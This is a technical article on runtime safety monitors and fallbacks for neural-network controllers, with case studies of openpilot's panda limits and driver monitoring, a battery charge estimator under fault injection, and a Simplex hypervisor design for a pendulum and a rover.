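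In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai concludes from this design that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so users may freely change the model. It also concludes that in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option".

The first claim is true in the narrow sense used by ISO 26262, where functional safety concerns the risk from malfunctioning electronics. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. If a random number generator replaced the network, the panda would still enforce its limits, but the car would wander from side to side within them until the driver pressed the brake. It would not be safe to ride in without an attentive driver.

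Skoglund and colleagues would rely on a simple monitor only if it could intervene in every failure of the AI program. The panda can't, and comma.ai leaves the remaining failures to the driver as the fallback controller. comma.ai argues that this is normal, since no driver-assistance system on the market came with guarantees about how well it perceives the road or plans a path. That is a fair reply to the charge that openpilot is unusually lax, but it does not show that drivers can handle the failures left to them, and several kinds of failure test their ability to do so.

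The panda cannot catch a gentle steering command in the wrong direction, because it has no map or camera to distinguish such a command from a correct one. If the network mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and steers left at 0.25 m/s², a tenth of the limit, the panda passes every command and the car reaches the line after about 2.6 seconds. A path halfway between the motorway and an exit, which leads into the divider, can also stay within the limits. An attentive driver has time to correct these errors, more than in a violent swerve, but a slow drift is also easier to overlook.

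Failure to brake is harder to defend against, because the panda can block commands but cannot tell when the car needs to brake. If the network misses a stationary lorry and keeps the car at 108 km/h, the panda receives only permissible messages or none at all, so it has nothing to block. comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that openpilot may not cope with stationary vehicles in its lane and may not stop in time when the car ahead brakes suddenly.

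The envelope prevents some emergency stops even when the network correctly calls for them. From 108 km/h, braking at 3.5 m/s² takes about 129 metres. If the lorry comes into view at 100 metres and openpilot immediately brakes at the limit, the car still hits it at about 50 km/h. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 56 metres plus the distance covered while reacting. The car's own emergency braking is another safeguard where openpilot leaves it in place, as it does on Teslas.

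Even with steering, inaction can be dangerous. On a motorway bend with a radius of 900 metres, a car at 108 km/h has to accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² to stay in its lane. If openpilot's steering drops out and the wheels straighten, the car is a metre off course after 1.4 seconds. In the tightest bend that the envelope allows, this takes 0.9 seconds, the same time as with the worst wrong command. Under comma.ai's 2018 requirements, a driver who loses steering assistance in a turn should have at least one second before the car strays significantly. "Always safe" therefore means safe for a driver who takes over within about a second. The panda's own interventions also depend on the driver taking over in time, because a dropped steering message in a bend is also a loss of steering.

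### Monitoring the driver

The argument fails if the driver looks down at a phone for two seconds. At a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the car moves about 5 metres sideways in that time, more than the width of a lane. The missed lorry is worse, because the car travels 60 metres in two seconds at 108 km/h.

comma.ai's answer is driver monitoring. A camera inside the car faces the driver, and software looks for signs of distraction. It gives a series of escalating warnings, and a driver who ignores them may find openpilot unavailable for a while. This shortens the periods in which nobody is supervising the road, which is exactly what the panda's limits need.

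However, driver monitoring is itself a neural network running on the main computer, and the panda doesn't check its output. The claim that functional safety doesn't depend on a neural network therefore holds only if the driver's attention counts as someone else's responsibility. In the same blog post, comma.ai made attention the first of three principles and told users to leave the monitoring code alone, which is hard to square with saying that nothing on the main computer matters for safety. comma.ai is now more careful in *Safety*, where it calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient". *Limitations* warns that the monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive person. Darkness, glare, a covered camera or a face outside the frame can defeat it.

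Phones are a good test of driver monitoring because they are a common distraction. In 2026, comma.ai trained a new version of the monitoring network with labels from a larger AI model. It tested the network on 1,000 hand-labelled images and on 80 images of phones that were mounted on the dashboard but not in use. When set to raise no false alarms on the mounted phones, the network detected about half of the phones that drivers were using. A more sensitive setting would detect more of them but would also warn drivers who weren't using their phones.

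Phone use while openpilot was engaged fell significantly across 71 devices after the update, based on comma.ai's comparison of a 60-day period before it with a 20-day period after it. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the devices ran development versions whose users may not be typical. The new network also measured phone use, so a phone it could not detect would not have counted in either period.

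comma.ai also loosened the monitoring slightly. The software now allows drivers to look further in the direction of a turn, which removed about 7% of all alerts. This is probably the right trade, since drivers should look where they are going and people learn to ignore a system that complains too often. It is still a decision about how much inattention to miss, and it sits outside the panda's tested code. In a vehicle with no driver, the whole argument would fall away.

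### Testing the filter and policing modified versions

The main advantage of keeping the safety code apart from the network is that the code is small enough to test thoroughly. It is written in C, and comma.ai automatically checks it against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for avoiding error-prone C code. Compiler warnings count as errors. Each supported car variant has its own tests, and together the tests must run every line of the safety code at least once.

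A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so comma.ai also uses mutation testing. A tool plants small errors in the code, for example by changing a "greater than" to a "less than", and checks that at least one test fails. With *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai replaced a tool that took 45 minutes with one that takes 30 seconds. It also cut the running time of the safety tests by 31% by testing values close to each limit instead of the whole range. For a torque limit of 100 units, that might mean testing 99, 100 and 101. This suits simple comparisons but could miss an error that appears only far from the limit, such as a very large number that overflows its storage and becomes a small one.

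Other tests use real hardware. According to *Welcome to panda*, comma.ai runs the safety checks on every current version of the board and measures how it sends, receives and forwards CAN messages. The company also has ten of its devices in a closet continuously replaying recorded drives on the latest software, and it tests in vehicles before each release.

These tests give good evidence that the panda enforces its limits as written. They give much less evidence about whether ordinary drivers can cope with every command inside those limits. For that, comma.ai relies on the ISO figures and its own injection tests. The company says it observes ISO 26262 guidelines, which is a weaker claim than certification by an outside body. Its project page, *openpilot*, still describes the program as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and offers no warranty.

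Because the code is open source, anyone can publish a modified version, known as a fork. comma.ai's rules forbid forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. A fork that changes anything in the safety code may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for whatever it changed, and pass them all. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans the fork's developers and users from its servers.

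One fork, sunnypilot, repeats the policy for its users in *Prohibited Safety Modifications*. Official sunnypilot versions may not weaken the monitoring, keep controlling speed after the driver presses the brake, or resume speed control automatically when the driver releases it. These braking rules cover acceleration and deceleration but do not mention steering. comma.ai has a broader requirement that pressing the brake must give the driver back manual control of the whole vehicle.

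The strongest penalty in the policy is a ban from the servers, which deters only people who value access to them. A banned user can still drive with panda firmware compiled without the limits, and openpilot's network will steer through the modified board as before.

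## A battery charge estimator and its monitor

openpilot relies on a driver who can take over within about a second. An electric car charging overnight in a garage has nobody to take over, so whatever protects its battery has to work alone. Skoglund and colleagues, who work at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a case of this kind in 2025. They took a neural network that estimates how full a battery is, outlined a monitor for it, and corrupted the network's inputs to find out how far its estimates would go wrong.

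### How a wrong estimate can overheat a battery

A battery's state of charge is the charge it still holds, as a percentage of its capacity. No sensor measures this directly. Conventional software counts the current flowing in and out, or waits until the battery is at rest and looks up the charge that matches its voltage. Small errors build up in the count, and a battery in use is seldom at rest. The relationship between the measurements and the charge also changes with temperature, age and the rate of discharge. A neural network can learn this relationship from recorded data.

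Suppose a car has a 60 kWh battery, its charge estimate is 10 percentage points too low, and charging stops only when the estimate reaches 100%. The battery is full when the software shows 90%, and a 7 kW home charger then pushes in another 6 kWh over about 50 minutes. Real cars have other limits to guard against this error.

Overcharging can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell, as Brewer, Nasser and colleagues (2018) explain in an analysis for NHTSA. The lithium can grow into needles that pierce the separator, the thin layer between the two electrodes, and current through the hole heats the cell. Above a certain temperature, the cell may keep heating itself after the current stops unless something cools it. At even higher temperatures, it reaches thermal runaway, which nobody can stop and may spread to neighbouring cells.

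The appendices to their report, NHTSA's *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018), describe how an estimate can fail. An estimate that is too low, stuck at a single value or missing can lead to overheating. The tables list no hazard for an estimate that is too high. This is slightly optimistic, because such an estimate could let the battery discharge too far, and a second team working on the same report listed deep discharge followed by recharging as a cause of overheating.

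### A limit on voltage and temperature

The study uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings in a sequence. RISE took a version that other researchers had already trained on recordings from one model of LG cell. It takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, produces one estimate, and then starts on the next 300. The recordings cover only six discharge cycles and no charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe that their results illustrate charging too, which is plausible but untested.

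The monitor, which contains no AI, reads the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent thermal runaway. The study gives no limits, but a monitor might use, for example, 4.2 volts, the usual full-charge voltage of such cells, and 45 °C. If a cell reached 4.25 volts while the network's estimate was 90%, the monitor could block the estimate without knowing the true charge. This resembles the torque check on an engine, which also has a single upper limit.

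The monitor cannot distinguish a 40% charge from a 55% charge, because the voltage changes little in the middle of the range and also varies with the load. It doesn't need to, because neither level is dangerous.

Voltage gives an earlier warning than temperature, which rises only once something has gone wrong. Engineers therefore have to set the temperature limit well below the point where a cell starts to heat itself, or cutting the current might come too late.

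The study also doesn't specify which voltage the monitor reads, which matters because a monitor on the pack voltage can miss a fault in one cell. A full pack of 96 cells in series measures about 403 volts. If one weak cell is at 4.5 volts and the others average just under 4.2, the total is still 403. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) describes this difficulty in large stationary batteries, which have no dedicated sensor for each cell. The safeguards that Brewer and colleagues list for cars include cell voltage sensors.

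### What the car does without an estimate

When the monitor blocks the estimate, something also has to stop or restrict charging, because NHTSA lists a missing estimate among the causes of battery overheating. Skoglund and colleagues leave fallback strategies to future work.

Brewer and colleagues say the car can open its main contactors (the heavy switches that connect the battery to the rest of the vehicle), limit charging, or run on reduced power. The contactors need power to stay closed, so they open if the low-voltage supply fails. But a contactor can weld shut, so the report calls for the battery's controller to check the contactors' actual position and, if one has welded, to bring the battery to a safe state within an estimated 200 milliseconds.

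The choice is easy in a garage, where the car opens the contactors, leaves the cooling on and alerts the owner's phone. Brewer and colleagues also suggest sounding the horn.

Opening the contactors cuts the drive power, and NHTSA's tables list a sudden loss of power in fast, heavy traffic as ASIL C. A better response might be to continue on reduced power, track the charge by counting current from the last trusted estimate, and stop regenerative braking from charging the battery. The fallback controller would then be the conventional method that the network replaced.

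The monitor also has to act on the raw measurements, because the network's estimates can come too late. If the sensors report ten times a second, the network produces an estimate only every 30 seconds. For faults that could cause a thermal event, Brewer and colleagues estimate that the car has between 200 and 700 milliseconds to reach a safe state, depending on the fault.

### One stuck bit

RISE tested the network by fault injection, which means introducing errors on purpose. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number in a form like scientific notation. The first bit is the sign, the next 11 are the exponent, which sets the scale, and the other 52 are the digits. The team fixed one bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from clean data. Testing both values for bits 3 to 64 of the voltage, current and temperature gave 372 combinations.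 The team skipped the first two bits because a fault there could crash the program instead of changing the estimate.

The exponent bits mattered far more than the digit bits, whose influence fell steeply from one bit to the next. The software scales every input to a number between 0 and 1, and in the recorded data bits 3 to 10 were already 1, so fixing them at 1 changed nothing. Fixing them at 0 caused large errors. For example, a 0 in bit 3 shrinks any input almost to zero.

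| Input | Effect on the estimate | Exponent bits that mattered when stuck at 1 | Where the error was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest | 11 and 12 | Bit 11, below about 44% charge |
| Current | Smaller | 11 and 12 | Bit 12, above about 73% charge |
| Temperature | Smallest | 12 only | Bit 12, below about 33% charge |

The state of charge matters because a 1 stuck in bit 11 changes some scaled values but not others. It leaves 0.8 unchanged, because that bit is already 1, but turns 0.4 into 1.6. The fault therefore affects the scaled voltage only when it falls below 0.5 as the battery drains. The temperature stayed close to 1 throughout, so it was sensitive to faults only in bit 12.

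The size of an input error did not reliably predict the size of the output error. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than they distorted the other inputs, but the estimates changed least when the stuck bits were in the temperature data. This suggests that the network gives its inputs different weights.

A simple range check would catch the 1.6, since no scaled input should exceed 1. It would miss bit 11 stuck at 0, which turns 0.8 into 0.2. A scaled voltage of 0.2 suggests a nearly empty battery, so the network would probably estimate the charge too low, which is the dangerous direction. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because it measured only how far estimates moved, not whether they rose or fell.

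RISE did not test the monitor. The experiment shows that a single stuck bit can make the network's estimates badly wrong, which is a good reason to have a monitor, but it provides no evidence that this monitor would block those estimates in time.

### When one sensor misleads both

The monitor is well suited to handling a faulty current sensor because it doesn't use that sensor's readings. If the sensor reads too low during charging, which NHTSA lists among the causes of overheating, the false value reaches only the network. A faulty voltage sensor could affect both, because the monitor also reads voltage, the input to which the network proved most sensitive.

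Suppose the voltage sensor sticks at 3.7 volts while the cell's actual voltage rises to 4.3. The network receives a value typical of a half-full battery and will probably keep its estimate low. The monitor compares 3.7 with its limit of 4.2 and lets the estimate through. Only the temperature check remains, and it responds late. This single failure defeats both the estimate and the main check on it, although Brewer and colleagues write that defeating a battery's safety strategy should require two fully independent failures.

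The RISE experiment doesn't reproduce this case. The team changed the input values after scaling, so the faults resemble a memory error in the network's computer more than a broken sensor. A monitor with its own connection to the sensor would still receive the correct voltage. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor should detect stuck faults in the input data, but voltage and temperature limits can't catch a stuck value that falls within them.

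ISO 26262 suggests remedies for sensors in general, including comparing redundant inputs and checking one kind of sensor against another. In a pack of 96 cells, software could compare the sum of the cell voltages with a separate measurement of the whole pack. If a shared circuit makes every cell read 0.3 volts low, the sum is almost 29 volts short and the fault is obvious. When only one cell's sensor reads 0.3 volts low, the gap may be too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error, but comparing that cell with its neighbours would reveal the fault.

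The monitor can also check the voltage reading against the current. If a 60 kWh battery takes in 7 kW for three hours, its charge rises by about 35 percentage points, and a voltage reading that hasn't changed in that time points to a stuck sensor. This check is simple but slow. Brewer and colleagues also recommend an auxiliary processor to validate the sensor inputs. That processor needs a separate measurement, because reading the same stuck sensor would give it the same wrong number.

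### Which standard covers which part

Skoglund and colleagues use the monitor as the border between two standards. ISO 26262 covers the car's function as a whole, the monitor and the other conventional parts, including the code that prepares data for the network. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. A mistake in the code that scales the voltage falls under ISO 26262. If a network trained on new cells gives low estimates for a ten-year-old battery, ISO/PAS 8800 applies. It calls for evidence on the quality of the training data, and the assumptions behind that data have to remain valid while the car is in use.

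ISO 21448 covers systems that can perform inadequately without malfunctioning. It applies where safety depends on perceiving the surroundings through complex sensors such as cameras, radar or lidar. RISE left it out because a battery has no such sensors, but it would be central for openpilot.

As of early December 2026, ISO is revising all three:

- **ISO 26262.** The 2018 edition is in force. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on drafts for the next edition, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*. The scope of both drafts still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has failed.
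- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is a publicly available specification, a less settled kind of document than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered the first two parts of a full standard, ISO 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements, with details for methods such as machine learning to follow in later parts. A separate ISO report on applying the 2024 document to automotive uses began in June.
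- **ISO 21448.** ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is in force, and the next edition has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026.

The draft parts of ISO 26262 exempt systems already under development when the new edition appears, so a battery project that starts now could finish under the 2018 rules.

### Splitting a safety requirement

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a detailed safety requirement normally inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements above it. ASIL decomposition is the exception, and lets engineers divide a requirement between two parts and develop at least one of them to a lower level. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018).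 *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which the car verifies this independence while running, so that engineers can add new components later.

The car must stop charging when the battery is full. NHTSA rates the risk of overcharging for a car left charging unattended in a garage while people are in the house. This situation is common, and a fire could cause severe but probably survivable injuries. Most people could not avoid the harm because they might not notice the fire. These factors give a rating of ASIL C. The rating drops to B if the house has fire alarms, but a carmaker can't count on every customer having them.

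ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level C requirement into one at level B and one at level A. If the monitor takes B and the network takes A, developers have to show that the network meets a safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated the share of the standard's software methods that still apply to such a component, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. For a component with a clear specification but internal workings that engineers can't interpret, the share was 97% for testing methods but only 26% for verification methods. A charge estimator fits this description well, since a laboratory can measure the true charge. Engineers could test it thoroughly but not inspect it. They could instead give level A to a conventional current counter and leave the network out of the safety argument.

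The other permitted split is C and QM (quality management). The monitor must meet level C in full, while the network needs only ordinary quality control, with no special safety measures. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes this arrangement for trained models in general. Before using it, engineers have to analyse the failures that could affect both parts, or spread from one to the other, and remove their causes.

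If the estimator and its monitor share a voltage sensor, that undermines either split. The shared sensor has no independent backup, so it has to meet level C itself, or the car needs a second sensor.

Even with separate sensors, the monitor can meet the requirement alone only if it also covers every dangerous failure of the network. The maximum voltage limit covers an estimate that is too low or stuck while the battery charges. The monitor also needs a minimum voltage limit to prevent deep discharge when the estimate is too high.

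Fast charging is harder to cover. A car may use the estimate to decide how much current to accept, and a nearly full battery tolerates less current than a half-empty one. If the estimate is too low, a fast charger could deposit lithium inside the cells while the voltage and temperature stay within their limits. The monitor would not intervene, so safety would still depend partly on the network. Engineers could remove this dependence by capping the current at a level that is safe for any state of charge, but every fast charge would then take longer.

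## A pendulum and a rover steered by neural networks behind a hypervisor

RISE outlined a monitor for its battery network but did not test it, and left the fallback for later work. A team at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, has built and run both a monitor and a fallback for two small machines. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026; preprint September 2025) describes a motorised pendulum and a wheeled rover, each controlled by a neural network that a simpler program can cut off. Both are laboratory systems running on development boards, so the results are evidence about a design but provide little evidence about production ECUs.

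### A monitor built around the fallback controller

The design follows Lui Sha's Simplex architecture from the 1990s. Sha and colleagues wanted to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, and later to update control software while a machine was running. As in the designs described earlier, a monitor chooses between an unverified high-performance controller and a simple, verified fallback.

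The monitor decides by checking whether the fallback controller could still recover if it took over now. The panda instead applies fixed limits to each command. A Simplex monitor may let a violent command through when the machine is far from any state the fallback couldn't recover from, and may switch to the fallback after a mild command when the machine is close to one. The envelope is therefore the set of states the fallback can handle, and a better fallback makes it larger.

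The fallback does not need to do the same job as the program it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. The rover's network steers it along a corridor, while the fallback can only slow or stop it.

### Two virtual machines on one chip

A neural network usually runs on a full operating system such as Linux, with a framework such as PyTorch and many third-party libraries. The developers of this software did not follow safety standards, and each piece gives attackers another way in. They also optimized for average speed, so an occasional answer may arrive much later than usual. Nesti and colleagues therefore distrust this software as well as the network itself.

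The pendulum and the rover isolate their neural networks with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The hypervisor, CLARE, runs directly on the hardware, beneath the operating systems, and assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine. In the pendulum, the untrusted virtual machine runs Linux on three of the chip's four main cores. The trusted one uses the remaining core to run Erika3, a small operating system for tasks with strict deadlines.

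The pendulum is a standard test of real-time control. A motor turns a horizontal arm with a pole swinging freely at its end, and the controller has to move the arm to keep the pole upright. The network has 769 adjustable numbers, which the team set in simulation by running an evolutionary algorithm for 250 generations. Conventional controllers can also do this job, as the team acknowledges, so the pendulum mainly tests the supervision of the network.

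One control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds and works as follows:

1. The trusted virtual machine reads the angles of the arm and the pole and works out how fast each is moving.
2. It sends these four numbers to the untrusted virtual machine through a channel that the hypervisor provides.
3. The network calculates a motor command and returns it through another channel, which holds only the latest value.
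4. The trusted virtual machine, which also runs the fallback controller, sends either the network's command or the fallback's to the motor.

The kill switch is the choice in step 4, where the trusted side can stop using the network's value while the network keeps running. The untrusted virtual machine has no access to the motor, so a crash or break-in there can affect the pendulum only through that value, which the trusted side can ignore. CLARE can also shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a clean copy, but the team left that feature out of the study.

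The appeal for a carmaker is that it would have to certify little software. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, which describes an earlier design from the same group, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues argued that only the hypervisor and the trusted side need certification. That design was more ambitious than the later experiments, with several different networks voting on each command and an optional simulator that ran a copy of the controller ahead of real time to spot trouble early. The simulator would sit on the untrusted side because it contains a copy of the network, so its alarms could only supplement the monitor.

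The 2026 article discloses that three of the seven people who wrote it hold shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE. They therefore have an interest in showing that a hypervisor is the right way to isolate a network, though this doesn't invalidate the measurements.

### When the fallback can still save the pole

The fallback controller multiplies each of the four deviations from balance by a fixed number and adds the results to get a motor command. This brings the pole back upright if it leans slightly and moves slowly, but not if it has fallen too far. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the fallback returns the pole to balance.

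Nobody can calculate the exact boundary of this region for the pendulum. The team instead looked for the largest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that fits inside it. A state x lies inside the ellipsoid if

xᵀPx < 1

Here x is the list of four deviations, and P is a four-by-four grid of fixed numbers that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The formula reduces the state to one number, which the team calls an instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

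A simplified example uses only the pole's tilt, in radians, and its angular speed, in radians per second. If P is the diagonal matrix diag(25, 1), the index is 25 times the tilt squared plus the speed squared.

| State (tilt, speed) | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 25 × 0.01 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (0.18, 0.5) | 25 × 0.0324 + 0.25 | 1.06 |
| (0.05, 0.1) | 25 × 0.0025 + 0.01 | 0.07 |

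At an index of 0.50, the pole leans about 6 degrees and the network can stay in control. At 1.06, the pole leans about 10 degrees and the fallback controller takes over. The fallback keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. At 0.07, for example, the pole leans about 3 degrees and hardly moves.

A pole that leans 0.18 radians and is returning to upright at 0.5 radians per second also scores 1.06, because squaring removes the direction. Changing the two zeros in P to 3 corrects this by adding the term 6 × tilt × speed to the formula. The index is then 1.60 for the falling pole and 0.52 for the returning one.

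The most dangerous error would be an ellipsoid that extends outside the region of attraction, because the monitor would then treat some states as safe even though the fallback couldn't recover from them. Nesti and colleagues checked for this in simulation by repeatedly sampling points on the ellipsoid's boundary and varying the parameters of their pendulum model by 5%. They found no point from which the fallback failed, but acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none.

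The result also suggests that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, so the monitor sometimes takes over when the network could safely have continued. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, criticise fixed ellipsoids as quick to check but too cautious for machines with complicated dynamics. They built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated in advance which states the fallback can recover from on bends of different tightness, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback setting. While the robot drives, the monitor only has to look up the regions for the bend ahead.

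### Why control returns at 0.1 and not at 1

Suppose the monitor used a single threshold of 1 both to take control from the network and to return it, and the network kept pushing the pole the wrong way. The fallback would take over at 1.01 and bring the index down to 0.99. The network would then regain control and push it back to 1.01. Since the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, control could switch hundreds of times a second. Each switch can make the motor command jump, and alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if either one alone would keep it stable.

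With thresholds of 1 and 0.1, the fallback has to bring the pole nearly to rest before the network regains control. The index grows with the square of the deviations, so 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance from balance to the edge of the ellipsoid. A faulty network then takes time to push the state back to the edge. This gap between the thresholds is called hysteresis, and heating thermostats use it too, switching on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

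Either controller can therefore be in control at the state (0.1, 0.5), which has an index of 0.50. The network is in control if the pole has drifted there from balance, and the fallback is in control if the pole is recovering from 1.06.

The team chose 0.1 by trial. A higher value would return control to the network sooner but leave less room before the next switch. Jäger and colleagues varied the return threshold between 80% and 100% of its maximum on their simulated robot and found no systematic difference. However, their robot returned control only inside a smaller region than the one that triggered the switch, so even the 100% setting left a gap between the two.

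Hysteresis slows the switching but doesn't end it. If the network has a permanent fault, it regains control every time the index falls below 0.1, pushes the pole towards the edge, and loses control again. In a car, engineers would want to count the interventions and lock the network out after a few.

### 24 microseconds to spare

In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds, or 0.02% of the monitor's 2-millisecond cycle. Sending the state to the other virtual machine, running the network and getting the command back took much longer, between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds.

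The command has to arrive within the 4-millisecond control cycle, and the worst case left 24 microseconds, or 0.6% of the cycle. If each measurement came from one cycle, the 10,000 measurements cover 40 seconds of balancing. Linux doesn't guarantee an upper limit on such delays, and the slowest answer took almost 14 times as long as the fastest, so an answer could well miss the deadline in a longer run.

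A late answer from the network shouldn't topple the pole, because the monitor also checks whether the network's channel contains a fresh message and can switch to the fallback if Linux misses a deadline. The monitor is therefore a watchdog timer as well as a safety monitor. The thin margin mostly threatens availability, since the fallback may take over when the network's command would have been fine.

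A wrong command that arrives on time is more dangerous, and detecting it and reacting to it must together take less than the fault-tolerant time interval. If the index crosses 1 just after a check, the monitor may take up to 2 milliseconds to detect this, and the control task may take up to another 4 milliseconds to send the fallback's command. The pole can keep moving outwards for those 6 milliseconds, so the gap between the ellipsoid and the true edge of the region of attraction has to be wide enough to allow for that movement.

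In the simplified example, suppose the pole has a tilt of 0.18 radians and a speed of 0.5 radians per second when the index crosses 1, and a wrong command accelerates its fall by 50 radians per second squared. After 6 milliseconds, the tilt is about 0.184, the speed is 0.8 and the index is 1.49. Whether the fallback can still save the pole depends on the true recoverable region, which extends beyond the ellipsoid by an unknown amount. Nesti and colleagues did not express that gap as a time, so nobody can complete the calculation for their pendulum.

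In the published demonstration, someone pushed the pole hard, and the network's response drove the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network resumed control. This shows that the mechanism works when a disturbance causes the trouble. A faulty network that issues the worst possible command at the worst moment would be a harder test.

### Predicting before switching

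A monitor that looks only at the current state may act too late, because a single bad command could carry the machine out of the region of attraction before the next check. Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteeing stability requires simulating the pendulum one step ahead. They left out this simulation because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but without the simulation the pendulum has no proof of safety.

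Prediction helped in a simulation of adaptive cruise control in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023). A small neural network controlled a car following another. The monitor calculated a range certain to contain each car's next position, given known limits on sensor noise and other disturbances. If the smallest possible gap 50 milliseconds ahead was 5 metres or less, the rear car braked at 3 m/s². It braked at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds and avoided the crash that happened without the monitor.

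Predicting one step ahead may not be enough on real hardware, however. Jäger and colleagues deliberately reversed their robot's turn commands to make its steering fail, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, one step of 50 milliseconds kept the robot within its 1-metre limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the physical robot strayed as far as 11 metres while driving circles at 1 metre per second.

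| Prediction on the physical robot | Largest deviation from the path | Did it stay within 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (50 ms) | 11.44 m | No |
| 5 steps (250 ms) | 2.31 m | No |
| 10 steps (500 ms) | 1.11 m | No, three violations |
| 15 steps (750 ms) | 0.68 m | Yes |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. The longer prediction compensates by making the monitor switch earlier, which also causes more interventions, some of them possibly unnecessary. The team then gave control to a neural network trained on a human operator's driving, set the prediction to 12 steps, and ran the robot three times on an urban test track. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run.

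These tests suggest that adding the one-step simulation the Pisa team left out might not guarantee the pendulum's stability. The simulation's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the machine. A car's behaviour varies with load, tyres and road surface, so engineers would have to choose a safety margin by experiment.

Longer predictions also take more computing time. The robot's monitor needed 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst of almost 82,000 cycles. The worst case fits easily in a 50-millisecond cycle, but it would use up the pendulum's entire 4 milliseconds. Bansal and colleagues propose a gentler intervention, in which the monitor sends the learned program the limits that its action broke. The program may then compute a new action, and the fallback acts only if that fails too. This could avoid many unnecessary stops, but the pendulum's network would have no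 time for a second attempt.

### Three zones around a rover

The Pisa rover has to drive to the end of a corridor about 2 metres wide without touching the walls or any obstacles. No simple set of equations describes everything that could go wrong there, so the team used distances instead of a region of attraction. The trusted virtual machine reads a lidar, discards points above the rover's height of half a metre, and keeps the distances straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side.

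The monitor sorts these distances into zones:

- **Outside all zones**, the network's command goes straight to the motors.
- **In zone 1**, the fallback controller caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second.
- **In zone 2**, the cap is 1 metre per second.
- **In zone 3**, closest to an obstacle, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

The last rule solves the problem of a permanently faulty network but requires a person nearby. The team found the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slip on the smooth corridor floor. To test the forward zones, the team sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time.

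In normal driving, the network can't command more than 1 metre per second, so the caps in zones 1 and 2 never take effect and only the stop can affect the rover. The team therefore staged two emergencies. In one, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In that time, the rover travels 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second and would travel 30 centimetres at 3 metres per second, not counting braking distance.

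In the other test, the team simulated an attack on the untrusted virtual machine, which has internet access. An outside message doubled the network's output, so the network could request up to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved between the walls, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor capped the rover's speed in the bends and on parts of the straight, and the rover reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

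This shows that the speed caps work, but it is weak evidence that the hypervisor can keep out an attacker. Nesti and colleagues sent the rover a number that its software already accepted, and did not try to break from one virtual machine into the other. They acknowledge that sending the number may not count as a proper cyberattack.

The side zones are the weakest part of the rover's protection. The team made them narrow because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a 2-metre corridor. It reasoned that the rover could still avoid a collision because the network never asks for more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the network, on the untrusted side, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover didn't hit a wall in that run, but the team's top-speed tests covered only obstacles straight ahead. Narrow side zones would have been safer with a speed cap in the trusted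 virtual machine.

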